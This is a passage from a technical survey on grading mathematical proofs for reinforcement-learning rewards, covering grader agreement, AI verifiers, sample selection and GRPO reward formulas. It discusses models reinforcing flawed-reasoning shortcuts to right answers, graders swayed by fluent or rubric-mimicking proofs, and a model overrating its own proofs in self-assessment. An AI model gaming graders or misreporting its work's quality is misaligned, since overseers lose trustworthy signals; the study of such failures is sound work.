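The kappa of 0.80 is an estimate that assumes both judges passed 43% of the proofs, the share that was correct in the whole corpus. The first two projects have similar percentages but very different kappas, mainly because faults were rare in one and common in the other. The percentages of scores that fell within one point of each other aren't directly comparable either, because two people marking at random would come that close 63% of the time on a scale from 0 to 3, but only 34% on a scale from 0 to 7.

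Dekoninck and colleagues also used the 90.4% agreement between their judges to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p². This gives p ≈ 5%. But if some errors are hard for everyone to see, both judges will tend to miss them, and the true error rate is higher than 5%.

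The most relevant result for penalty weights comes from *IMProofBench*, whose graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each solution. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was incorrect. Agreement may be better in the benchmark's ordinary grading, where people mark questions in their own specialty. Still, a mark for reasoning is likely to be much noisier than a mark for the answer, and a larger penalty for bad logic adds more of that noise to the reward.

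### Biases that affect penalties

Graders who know that an answer is right may look less carefully for errors. The low kappa on right-answer solutions is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that graders were lenient. Another explanation, from Uesato and colleagues, is that errors behind a right answer are subtler than the clear-cut ones that usually come with a wrong answer. The evidence from AI graders in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* is also inconclusive.

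A project can test its graders for leniency by hiding the final answer, including the line of the solution that states it, from half of them. If the graders who see a right answer find fewer faults in the same solutions than those who don't, they are being lenient. Alternatively, graders can mark the reasoning first, then see the answer and have a chance to revise their marks. They can still use the answer to correct their own misunderstandings, and the project has a record of every revision.

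Fluent writing can also hide a gap in a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect proofs and found only 114 in which the model stated that it couldn't solve the problem. All but five came from o3. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist at points where it appeared to be stuck, often when the problem it was solving had nothing to do with geometry.

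The corpus's instructions say that if a proof calls a step trivial and the reason isn't immediately obvious, the judge should assume the model doesn't know how to derive it. A proof also fails if it relies on a theorem that graders can't find with a quick online search. These rules give graders a reason to pause at confident phrases, though they don't measure how often such phrases mislead people.

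Graders also differ in severity, which kappa alone doesn't show. In the example above, both graders found faults in 22 solutions, so they were equally strict but disagreed about which solutions were faulty. Suppose instead that one grader finds faults in 35 solutions and the other in only nine of those 35. They still agree on 87%, and kappa is 0.36, but one grader now faults almost four times as many solutions as the other. Clearer instructions about what counts as a fault may fix this. Comparing how many faults each grader finds, or their average marks, shows whether they differ in severity or disagree about which solutions are faulty. Ospanov and colleagues' two experts differed by an average of 0.62 points per proof, but their overall averages were only 0.08 apart, so neither was noticeably harsher.

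Differences in graders' severity matter most when several people mark responses to the same problem. One grader who marks every response a point too low doesn't change the responses' advantages, but if two graders split the responses, those marked by the harsher grader will look worse than they are. Giving all the responses to a problem to the same grader avoids this, and a second grader can also mark the share that needs double marking.

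A single grader's strictness can also change over time. If a team has graders mark one model's solutions in March and another's in June, a change in strictness will look like a difference between the models. Mixing the models' solutions in every batch prevents this. Giving graders a few solutions they have already marked, without telling them, can show whether their strictness has changed.

### AI-written error reports

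AI graders can help people find errors by pointing to suspicious steps. After the first several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed up to four possible issues. They prompted the model to flag anything it was unsure about and not to give a verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

To check for bias, the team compared how often judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring, but it also gives no support to the judges' impression that they had become more accurate, because agreement should have risen if the summaries had helped them find errors that o4-mini also detected. The team withheld the summaries in experiments where o4-mini selected the best proof, to avoid any bias toward its choices.

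Kong and colleagues show graders the proof alongside assessments from several AI checks, with error analyses and predictions of the first wrong step. They instruct graders not to trust this material by default and to base the final label on their own mathematical judgment. Graders read the whole proof and record the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. If they can't decide whether something is fatal, recoverable or not an error, they send the case for discussion and adjudication.

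The same paper shows why that caution is necessary. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 21% of valid proofs, almost always because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions or notation choices. It also accepted 27% of invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 4% of valid proofs but accepted 62% of invalid ones, so a grader who relied on it would miss most of the faulty proofs.

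Telling graders to be sceptical of an AI report doesn't guarantee that they will be. A project can check whether they are by including some control questions with a deliberately wrong report, such as one that invents a fault or overlooks a fatal one. It can also have graders enter a provisional mark before they see the report.

Showing graders the same AI judgment can inflate their agreement. Ma and colleagues gave their experts an optional AI judgment to consult when marking. If two experts follow the same judgment, they will agree even when it is wrong. Agreement figures are more informative when at least one of the two graders works without AI help.

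### Which solutions to send to people

Human marks are expensive, so developers try to collect them where they will improve a reward model the most. Lightman and colleagues chose solutions for human graders to mark that their current reward model rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. Unless the automatic answer check was wrong, the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. In the main labelling phase, they retrained the reward model between rounds and used it to pick the next batch.

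They estimated that a strategy of this kind makes labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions. The estimate comes from a simulation in which a large reward model, not people, supplied the labels. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. For each training set, 80% of the chosen solutions were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. They then compared how quickly performance improved with and without this selection.

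The simulation differed slightly from OpenAI's work with people, in which the researchers retrained the selecting model between rounds. When they tried this in the simulation, the process was unstable and gave no further improvement. Training on the largest selected set also gave slightly worse results than the trend predicted, perhaps because the set used 200 of the 1,000 available solutions and so lacked variety.

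Only 13% of the solutions that OpenAI's human graders marked in the main phase reached the correct answer, so this way of choosing solutions is a poor fit for a rubric that penalizes invalid reasoning behind right answers. A project with this aim should give human graders solutions that reach the right answer but that an AI grader rates poorly, or on which repeated checks disagree.

Kong and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to choose proofs for expert review. An AI grader checked each proof several times, and the team kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied. If eight checks split four against four, for example, the proof is highly uncertain and worth an expert's time. However, if the AI grader misses an error every time, its verdicts are unanimous and no person sees the error.

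Selecting uncertain proofs also changes the balance of the training data. Most of these proofs turned out to be flawed, and adding more of them made Kong and colleagues' AI grader reject too often. It rejected 80% of invalid proofs, up from 72%, but accepted only 57% of valid ones, down from 66%. The team then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed further AI checks. With these added, the grader accepted 81% of valid proofs and still rejected 77% of invalid ones.

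Dekoninck and colleagues aimed to choose problems that models would solve about half the time. When models were solving around 65% of problems from national competitions, the team added harder ones from international competitions. A balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions may also help graders stay alert, since they may start to expect errors if almost every solution has one, or stop looking if almost none do.

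Every project should also send graders some solutions chosen at random, to measure how common a fault is in the model's ordinary output. Hand-picked solutions can't show this, and rubric authors need that rate when setting a penalty to estimate how many sound solutions graders will wrongly penalize.

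## Training an AI grader on human marks and testing it

QED-Nano, the small proof-writing model built by Qu and colleagues, wrote 1,024 proofs in a single training step, 16 for each of 64 problems. An expert spending ten minutes on each proof would need about 170 hours to mark them all. People therefore mark a sample, and an AI grader trained on those marks, or at least one that agrees with them, marks the rest. Developers also have to keep some human marks out of the grader's training to test it fairly.

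### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trained its grader

For DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample:

- 1 for a complete, rigorous proof that justifies every step
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
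- 0 for fatal errors or critical gaps

A proof that relies on a result from a published paper can't score 1 unless it also proves that result.

The AI grader, which Shao and colleagues call a verifier, receives the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It writes an analysis of any faults and then gives a score. If the output has the required format, the grader's reward is 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's. For a proof the expert scored 0, the reward is 1 if the grader also gives 0, and 0.5 if it gives 0.5.

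This reward does not depend on the grader's analysis. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert scores it 0. A grader that misses this error, marks a valid use of induction as wrong and gives 0 still earns the full reward. Its analysis would mislead anyone who used it to repair the proof.

The experts therefore scored the analyses too, and the team trained a second AI grader, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. An analysis gets 0 if every fault it reports is unfounded. Otherwise, it gets 0.5 if some of the faults are unfounded, it describes something inaccurately, or the score it gives doesn't fit the faults, and 1 if it has none of these problems. The team multiplied the first grader's reward by this quality score. In the example, the invented fault reduces the reward to 0.

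On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The extra check apparently made the explanations more reliable. However, the first grader had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so expert marks on the analyses before and after the check was added would be stronger evidence.

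The meta-verifier also doesn't check for missed errors. Its instructions tell it to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Suppose a grader reports one real but minor fault, misses a fatal one and gives 0.5. The analysis can still get full marks for quality, and only the expert's score of 0 reduces the reward. The grader therefore still has to learn to find errors from experts' scores on the proofs.

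When the proof-writing model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 24% of the model's reward on the quality of its self-assessment and 76% on the proof.

### Replacing the experts' labels

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues first had the AI grader analyse each proof several times to point experts to possible faults. They noticed that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and automated the whole process:

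1. The AI grader analyses a proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

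Both kinds of repetition help. If the grader detects a particular fault 30% of the time, eight independent attempts will catch it at least once 94% of the time. But if it also reports a nonexistent fault in 10% of its analyses of sound proofs, eight analyses of a sound proof will produce at least one false report 57% of the time, and the meta-verifier has to filter these out. Repetition can't help with a fault that the grader never detects, and a proof with such a fault gets a 1.

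These automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but give no agreement rate.

Experts marked the finished system's best competition proofs. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human scored 90, and full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. These results are good evidence that proofs passing so many checks are correct, but weaker evidence that the grader marked ordinary proofs reliably during training.

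### Three ways to detect false positives

Mang and colleagues compared how well three AI graders find false positives, which are right answers with invalid reasoning. The table gives each grader's F1 score, which combines the share of false positives it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A grader that scores 70% on both has an F1 of 0.7.

| AI grader | What guides it | F1 |
|---|---|---|
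| Process reward model (ReasonFlux-PRM-7B) | Earlier training on step-level marks | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B with a general prompt | A list of the six types of false positive | 0.55 |
| Rubric reward model | A rubric for the specific problem | 0.69 |

To build the rubric reward model, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point rubric for each problem, telling it to avoid vague terms such as "rigor" and criteria tied to one method. Gemini then marked solutions against the rubrics, and a small model learned to reproduce its marks. Human judgment entered indirectly, when people checked 1,320 of Gemini's marks and judged 12 too high and 7 too low.

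The comparison doesn't prove that rubrics caused the improvement, because the rubric reward model had learned from a much stronger model's marks and the general-prompt grader had no such training. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this. They considered using Gemini to score solutions without a rubric as a comparison, but estimated that scoring every step would take about 200 calls per problem, whereas writing a rubric takes one.

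Of the solutions that the rubric reward model scored 0 out of 10, 98.2% were false positives, and the share fell as the score rose. But 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 were still false positives. A reward based on these scores would be as high for those solutions as for sound ones, however heavily the designer penalized bad logic.

### What brings an AI grader close to expert marks

Ma and colleagues tested six models as graders of competition proofs. The table shows how far, on average, the models' marks were from experts' marks on a scale from 0 to 7.

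| AI grader | Problem and proof only | With marking scheme | With scheme and reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most, followed by the information it receives and then the wording of its instructions. In the table, the marking scheme looks at least as important as the model, because every model except GPT-4o did better with a scheme than o3 did without one. Adding a reference solution helped only o3.

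Without a scheme or reference solution, o3 gave too much credit to weak proofs. On proofs that experts had scored from 0 to 2, its scores averaged 1.7 points too high. This would be especially harmful on hard problems, where most of a model's attempts are weak.

The best prompt wording depended on the model. o3 graded better when told to apply the marking scheme flexibly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when told to follow it strictly. Having the grader judge whether a proof was right and list any errors before giving a mark improved o4-mini's grading but made o3's worse.

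Running o3 five times and taking the median mark reduced the average error from 0.98 to 0.93. The gain is small, but combining runs also makes the marks steadier.

Three of the models also graded proofs from their own families, and each made its largest errors there. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.4 points too high on average. DeepSeek-R1 marked its own 1.0 too high and Gemini's too high by almost as much, while o3 marked its own 0.4 too low. These errors are a reason to test a grader on proofs from the model it will train, although they don't show consistent favoritism.

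Ma and colleagues also read 50 solutions that their best grader had misgraded. It gave too much credit to proofs that copied the rubric's structure or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It was too harsh when it deducted twice for one flaw, penalized an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, or demanded needlessly detailed justification.

In the team's tests, o3 picked better proofs when it marked them on a finer scale. When it chose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, its choices averaged 4.14 points if it used the 0 to 7 scale and 2.48 if it only judged proofs right or wrong. The best possible choices would have averaged 4.62. Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the finer scale on the same problems, but they took the average of 32 judgments for each proof. Averaging many right-or-wrong verdicts also produces a fine-grained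 score, which may explain the difference.

### What a grader learns from human marks

Mahdavi and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on about 3,000 proofs that experts had marked right or wrong. Before training, the model accepted nearly every valid proof in a separate test set, but experts had passed only 23% of the proofs it accepted. After training, that figure rose to 54%, and the model still accepted 95% of the valid proofs.

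The same training barely helped on solutions to problems with a final answer. Mahdavi and colleagues had included equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers for each problem. Of the solutions the grader accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a difference within the noise. Meanwhile, the share of all right-answer solutions that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. The grader had become stricter without getting much better at telling right from wrong. They suspect that it had learned to notice missing justifications and other features of style more than mathematical errors.

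They also showed how a test set can hide this problem. A simple rule rejected any proof whose problem contained the word "triangle" and accepted any other proof that contained a divider made of three hyphens. It reached 65% accuracy on human-marked proofs, higher than GPT-4.1's 61%. The rule worked because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used the divider.

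### Results from 2026

Cheap AI graders can do well if they have a reference solution and only need to decide whether a proof passes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared five models' grades with human marks on 200 Olympiad proofs. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human marks on 87.5% of the proofs and cost $0.32 for the whole set. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% and cost $32.45. The difference in agreement is too small to rank them. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%, because people failed that share of the proofs.

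Grayzel then combined three cheap graders on 1,000 proofs. When a proof needed two of the three votes to pass, the graders passed 91% of the proofs that people had passed, but about a quarter of all the proofs they passed were ones that people had failed. Requiring all three votes reduced that share to about one in seven, but the graders then passed only 78% of the proofs that people had passed. The stricter rule suits a reward in which passing a flawed proof does more harm than rejecting a sound one.

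Ospanov and colleagues report weaker results on their 48 proofs with planted errors. When given the reference solution and marking scheme, none of the 14 models reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the human marks, while the two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Without that material, the best model reached 0.53. Some smaller models did worse with it because they couldn't follow the reference solution. Planted errors may be harder to catch because the surrounding proof is sound, so a grader can't rely on general signs of weak work.

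The same team improved some graders by having them argue for each mark from 0 to 7, then judge which argument was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66.

Repeating a check doesn't always help on hard problems. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that all had critical errors, and it passed seven. Taking the majority of five verdicts didn't fix this, and neither did giving the model a correct solution.

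### A test plan to run before training

The test should use problems that the grader hasn't trained on and solutions from the model it will mark. Qu and colleagues tested their grader on 438 human-marked solutions to 22 competition problems, and on solutions to 60 of their training problems with reference marks from Gemini 3 Pro. The second set was closer to what the grader would later mark, but it measured agreement with another AI grader.

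For training with GRPO, agreement should measure whether the grader gets the differences between responses to the same problem right. Qu and colleagues therefore subtracted each problem's average mark before comparing graders. In this invented example, both AI graders are off by an average of one point:

| | Marks for four solutions | Marks minus their average |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7, 5, 2, 2 | +3, +1, −2, −2 |
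| Grader A | 6, 4, 1, 1 | +3, +1, −2, −2 |
| Grader B | 7, 5, 4, 4 | +2, 0, −1, −1 |

Grader A is harsh but would produce the same advantages as the expert. Grader B is too generous to weak solutions and gets every difference from the average wrong by a point. On this measure, Qu and colleagues' choice of prompt cut the error from 1.57 to 1.21, while using a grader six times larger cut it only from 1.19 to 1.16. They chose the smaller, faster grader. It also helps to compare the grader's raw agreement with that of a second expert, and with the result of giving every solution the same verdict.

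Overall agreement can conceal a serious weakness in one of the four combinations of answer and reasoning, so the plan should measure each separately.

| Answer | Reasoning | Error to count | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | Grader faults the reasoning | Discourages sound methods |
| Right | Invalid | Grader passes the reasoning | Strengthens shortcuts |
| Wrong | Valid | Grader faults the reasoning | Removes deserved partial credit |
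| Wrong | Invalid | Grader passes the reasoning | Gives credit for nonsense |

With 100 solutions of each kind, a measured error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Some combinations may be too rare to collect naturally, but a tester can create them by inserting an invalid step into a valid solution while keeping its answer, or by changing only the answer line. Experts should confirm that the changes have the intended effect.

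The tester then has to weight the error rates by how often each combination occurs in training. In Mang and colleagues' human checks of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of sound right-answer solutions, 18% on MATH problems and 16% on Olympiad problems. But people had faulted only 14% of the right-answer MATH solutions, compared with 53% of the Olympiad ones, so 53% of Gemini's flags were wrong on MATH and only 13% on the Olympiad problems. The paper's headline precision of 98.1% is for the solutions that Gemini passed, not those it flagged.

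To test sensitivity to length and style, the tester can rewrite solutions without changing their mathematics and see whether the marks change. The rewrites can restate steps at greater length, add headings that echo the rubric, or replace tentative wording with confident wording. They should include flawed solutions as well as sound ones, since a polished bad proof is the greater risk. The tester should also check that a simple rule based only on length, formatting and topic does badly on the test set. If the rule does nearly as well as the grader, the set can't show whether the grader's marks depend on the mathematics.

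A correlation between length and marks is a weaker test of whether a grader favors long responses. Mang and colleagues found that longer responses were somewhat less likely to pass Gemini's check (a correlation of −0.24), which is evidence against a simple preference for length. But harder problems tend to produce longer responses, so the correlation doesn't show how a grader would mark a padded version of the same solution.

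A model's mistakes may change during training, so people should keep checking new solutions. After QED-Nano was trained, an experienced evaluator judged a sample of its proofs and compared the results with marks from Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored the benchmarks but not supplied the training reward. The evaluator's judgements matched Gemini's marks on most problems. The one large disagreement concerned a long, computation-heavy proof that the evaluator rejected for an algebraic error and too many gaps.

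## Combining reasoning marks and answer marks into one reward

A training algorithm needs a single number for each response, so the designer has to merge the answer mark and the reasoning mark. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

R = wA + (1 − w)P

Here A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, P is the reasoning mark from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on the answer. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *AutoRubric* to train a model on questions about images. Their P is the share of a problem's reasoning checkpoints that the solution meets. Problems have about 3.5 checkpoints on average, so if w is 0.5, each missed checkpoint lowers the reward by about 0.14.

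### When a flawed right answer outranks a sound wrong one

Suppose one response has a right answer and a low reasoning mark p, and another has a wrong answer and a high reasoning mark q. Their rewards are w + (1 − w)p and (1 − w)q. The flawed right answer earns more when

w ÷ (1 − w) > q − p

If q is 0.9 and p is 0.2, the reasoning marks differ by 0.7, so w has to be above 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.41, for the right answer to score higher. At w = 0.4, the wrong answer with sound reasoning scores slightly higher, with 0.54 against 0.52. At w = 0.45, it scores lower, with 0.495 against 0.56.

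The difference q − p can't exceed 1, so any w above 0.5 ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and the reasoning mark only ranks responses with the same outcome. Below 0.5, a wrong answer can outscore a right one if its reasoning mark is sufficiently higher. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tested answer weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on mathematics, with P as the share of correct steps. At 0.1, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one if its reasoning mark is more than 0.11 higher, which takes two more correct steps if both solutions have ten. At 0.5, a wrong answer can at most tie with a right one, and at 0.9 it always scores lower.

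A weight close to the threshold makes the order sensitive to grading errors. In the example with w = 0.45, the response with the right answer leads by only 0.065, so an error of 0.12 in either reasoning mark can reverse the order. A designer who cares which response ranks higher should choose a weight well away from the threshold.

### How group-relative training changes a penalty

Training may not discourage correct answers with flawed reasoning, even if they earn a lower reward than correct answers with sound reasoning. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so a penalized response can still score above that average.

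The calculations below apply GRPO's formula and are not experimental results. They assume that a right answer earns 1 if its reasoning is sound and 1 − d if its reasoning is flawed, while a wrong answer earns 0 however good its reasoning. They also assume the grader makes no mistakes, and they leave out GRPO's limits on the size of each update.

In a group of n responses, let s be the number of sound right answers and f the number of flawed ones. The average reward is (s + f(1 − d)) ÷ n. A flawed right answer is above this average, and training reinforces it, when

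d < 1 − s ÷ (n − f)

This requires at least one response that isn't a flawed right answer. For example, suppose a group of four has one sound right answer, one flawed right answer and two wrong ones. The rewards are 1, 1 − d, 0 and 0, and the threshold is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The table gives the advantages divided by the standard deviation.

| Penalty d | Sound right answer | Flawed right answer | Each wrong answer |
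|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2/3 | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 0.8 | +1.70 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A penalty of 0.5 sounds severe, but in this group it only makes training reinforce the shortcut less strongly than the sound method.

The threshold depends on how many sound solutions the group contains. For a group of eight with one flawed right answer, it falls as follows:

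| Sound right answers | Wrong answers | Penalty above which training discourages the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

The same penalty can therefore be too weak on a hard problem and more than enough on an easy one. With d = 0.3, training starts to discourage the flawed answer once five of the eight responses are sound. A moderate penalty may begin to work as the model improves, provided the model finds sound solutions at all.

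If no response in the group is soundly reasoned, any penalty below 1 still reinforces a shortcut that reaches the correct answer. At exactly 1, the shortcut earns the same reward as a wrong answer, so the model learns nothing from the group. Only a larger penalty would discourage the shortcut, and it would teach the model to prefer wrong answers to correct guesses.

When every answer is right, the size of the penalty stops mattering. Suppose three of four right answers are sound and the fourth is flawed. With d = 0.05 the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.95, and with d = 0.5 they are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. After division by the standard deviation, both groups have the same advantages: +0.58 for each sound answer and −1.73 for the flawed one. A larger penalty increases the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with n − 1 instead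 of n, which gives +0.5 and −1.5. Many also add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which matters only if d is tiny too.)

A trivial flaw in a group where every answer is right can thus be corrected more strongly than a wrong answer in the mixed groups above. This makes false alarms a particular problem. A grader that wrongly faults 17% of sound solutions, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the human checks by Mang and colleagues, would fault at least one of four sound solutions about half the time. If it faults exactly one, that solution gets an advantage of −1.73, even if the designer chose a small penalty as a precaution.

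Some versions of GRPO subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the all-right group, the flawed answer's advantage would then be −0.04 with d = 0.05 and −0.38 with d = 0.5, so the designer's choice of d would matter again. But removing the division has risks. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. On a later test, 76% of its outputs had the correct format after training with ordinary GRPO, but none did after training without the division.

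Another approach scales the penalty for bad reasoning with the group's success rate. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) splits each solution into segments called thoughts. In a right solution, correct thoughts earn a bonus and incorrect ones an equal penalty, both proportional to the share of right answers in the group. This is meant to let the model find answers first and improve its reasoning later. But on hard problems, where a shortcut may be the only success, the shortcut receives almost no penalty.

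### Sums, products, gates and separate scaling

A weighted sum can't combine a heavy penalty for flawed right answers with low rewards for wrong ones. The largest penalty for bad reasoning is 1 − w, where w is the weight on the answer mark, so a penalty above 2/3 requires w to be below 1/3. A wrong answer then earns more than a right one whenever its reasoning mark is at least 0.5 higher.

Other formulas avoid this conflict. To compare them, take four responses to one problem:

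- Sound and right: A = 1, P = 1
- Flawed but right: A = 1, P = 0.2
- Mostly sound but wrong: A = 0, P = 0.9
- Nonsense and wrong: A = 0, P = 0

The table gives each response's advantage after normalization.

| Reward | Sound, right | Flawed, right | Mostly sound, wrong | Nonsense, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | +1.36 | +0.24 | −0.17 | −1.43 |
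| Weighted sum, w = 0.3 | +1.34 | −0.22 | +0.31 | −1.44 |
| Product, A × P | +1.70 | −0.24 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Gate with a floor, A × (0.25 + 0.75P) | +1.59 | +0.12 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Separate normalization, equal weights | +1.05 | +0.12 | −0.07 | −1.11 |

Only multiplying the two marks discourages right answers reached by flawed reasoning without rewarding wrong answers reached by sound reasoning. *HaPRL* (2026) takes this approach to train an agent that searches images for evidence. Its AI grader marks the search only if the answer is right, which saves grading calls. But a good attempt that goes wrong near the end earns the same as nonsense, and the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with no right answers.

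A product is the simplest gated reward, in which reasoning counts only if the answer is right. A gate with a floor guarantees every right answer some credit. *StructReward* (2026) publishes a complete set of weights for a reward of this kind, used for reasoning about images:

R = 0.10F + 0.25A + 0.75A × S × (1 + 0.15C)

F is a mark for the required format, S measures how well the steps match a reference, and C checks that the last step agrees with the stated answer. If all the marks run from 0 to 1, a perfect response earns about 1.21, a correctly formatted right answer with no matching steps earns 0.35, and a wrong answer earns 0.10. In a group with one perfect response, one flawed right answer and two wrong ones, training reinforces the flawed answer if its S is above about 0.14, assuming C is 1. Most right answers with partly matching steps would exceed that threshold, despite the large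 weight on reasoning.

Separate normalization deals with a different problem. When the designer adds the marks before normalizing them, GRPO calculates the advantage from the total alone. With w = 0.5, a right answer with a reasoning mark of 0 and a wrong answer with a reasoning mark of 1 both earn 0.5. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves in general that responses with the same weighted total get the same advantage, whichever reward the points came from.

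Adding the marks first can also prevent the weights from having their intended effect. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, half the reasoning marks are 0.8, and the other half are 0.9. The answer marks have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reasoning marks only 0.05. Equal weights would then give answers ten times as much influence as reasoning.

Liu and colleagues therefore normalize each reward within the group, add the weighted results, and rescale the totals across the whole training batch. They illustrate the benefit with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, where the worse response earns neither reward. GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the better response earns one reward or both. With separate normalization, the advantages are twice as large when it earns both.

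The rule for comparing a flawed right answer with a sound wrong one becomes w ÷ (1 − w) > (q − p) × σA ÷ σP, where σA and σP are the standard deviations of the answer marks and reasoning marks in the group. For the four responses above, the threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.45. The threshold also varies between problems. If only one response in eight is right, σA is smaller than in an evenly split group, so the right answer counts for more, even if it was a lucky guess.

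Normalizing each reward separately can't resolve every tie. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that each earn one of two rewards, the first two for one quality and the third for the other. They suggest that their method would still produce a signal. Each reward does vary across the responses, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

Separate normalization can also magnify trivial differences. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to assist caregivers, notes that a reward with little variance but a consistent signal gets large advantages under this method. This helps if the reward records rare safety violations. But if the reward is an AI grader's reasoning mark, marks of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 have the same influence as 1, 1, 1 and 0. In practice, the choice may make little difference.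 *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 72.5% with separate normalization and 72.1% with a merged reward.

When one reward is much easier to earn than the other, gating the easier reward, so that only responses that earn the harder one can receive it, can matter more than the exact weights. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with one reward for the right answer and another for staying under a length limit. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. When they instead gave the length reward only to right answers, with the two rewards normalized separately, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The experiment tested length rather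 than reasoning quality, but the same could happen if a model finds it easier to write reasoning that gets good marks than to solve the problem.

A milder way to keep fluent reasoning from raising the reward for wrong answers is to score each wrong solution relative to other wrong solutions. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by centering the process scores according to outcome. For example, if a reward model gives three wrong solutions 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, subtracting their average leaves about −0.03, −0.03 and +0.07. The high average no longer adds to the reward, but the model being trained can still learn which wrong solution was best.

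*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the process score only when every answer in the group is wrong. If any answer is right, only the outcome counts. A response in the wrong format always gets −1. On a reading comprehension test, this rule gave slightly better accuracy than adding the rewards (70.7% against 69.9%). It provides a training signal on hard problems where a gated reward gives none, but right answers with flawed reasoning still get full reward. A designer could combine the two approaches by multiplying the process score by the outcome reward when at least one answer is right, and using the process score alone otherwise. Dividing by the standard deviation would still need care. If four wrong answers had process scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the best would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only right answer in a group of four.

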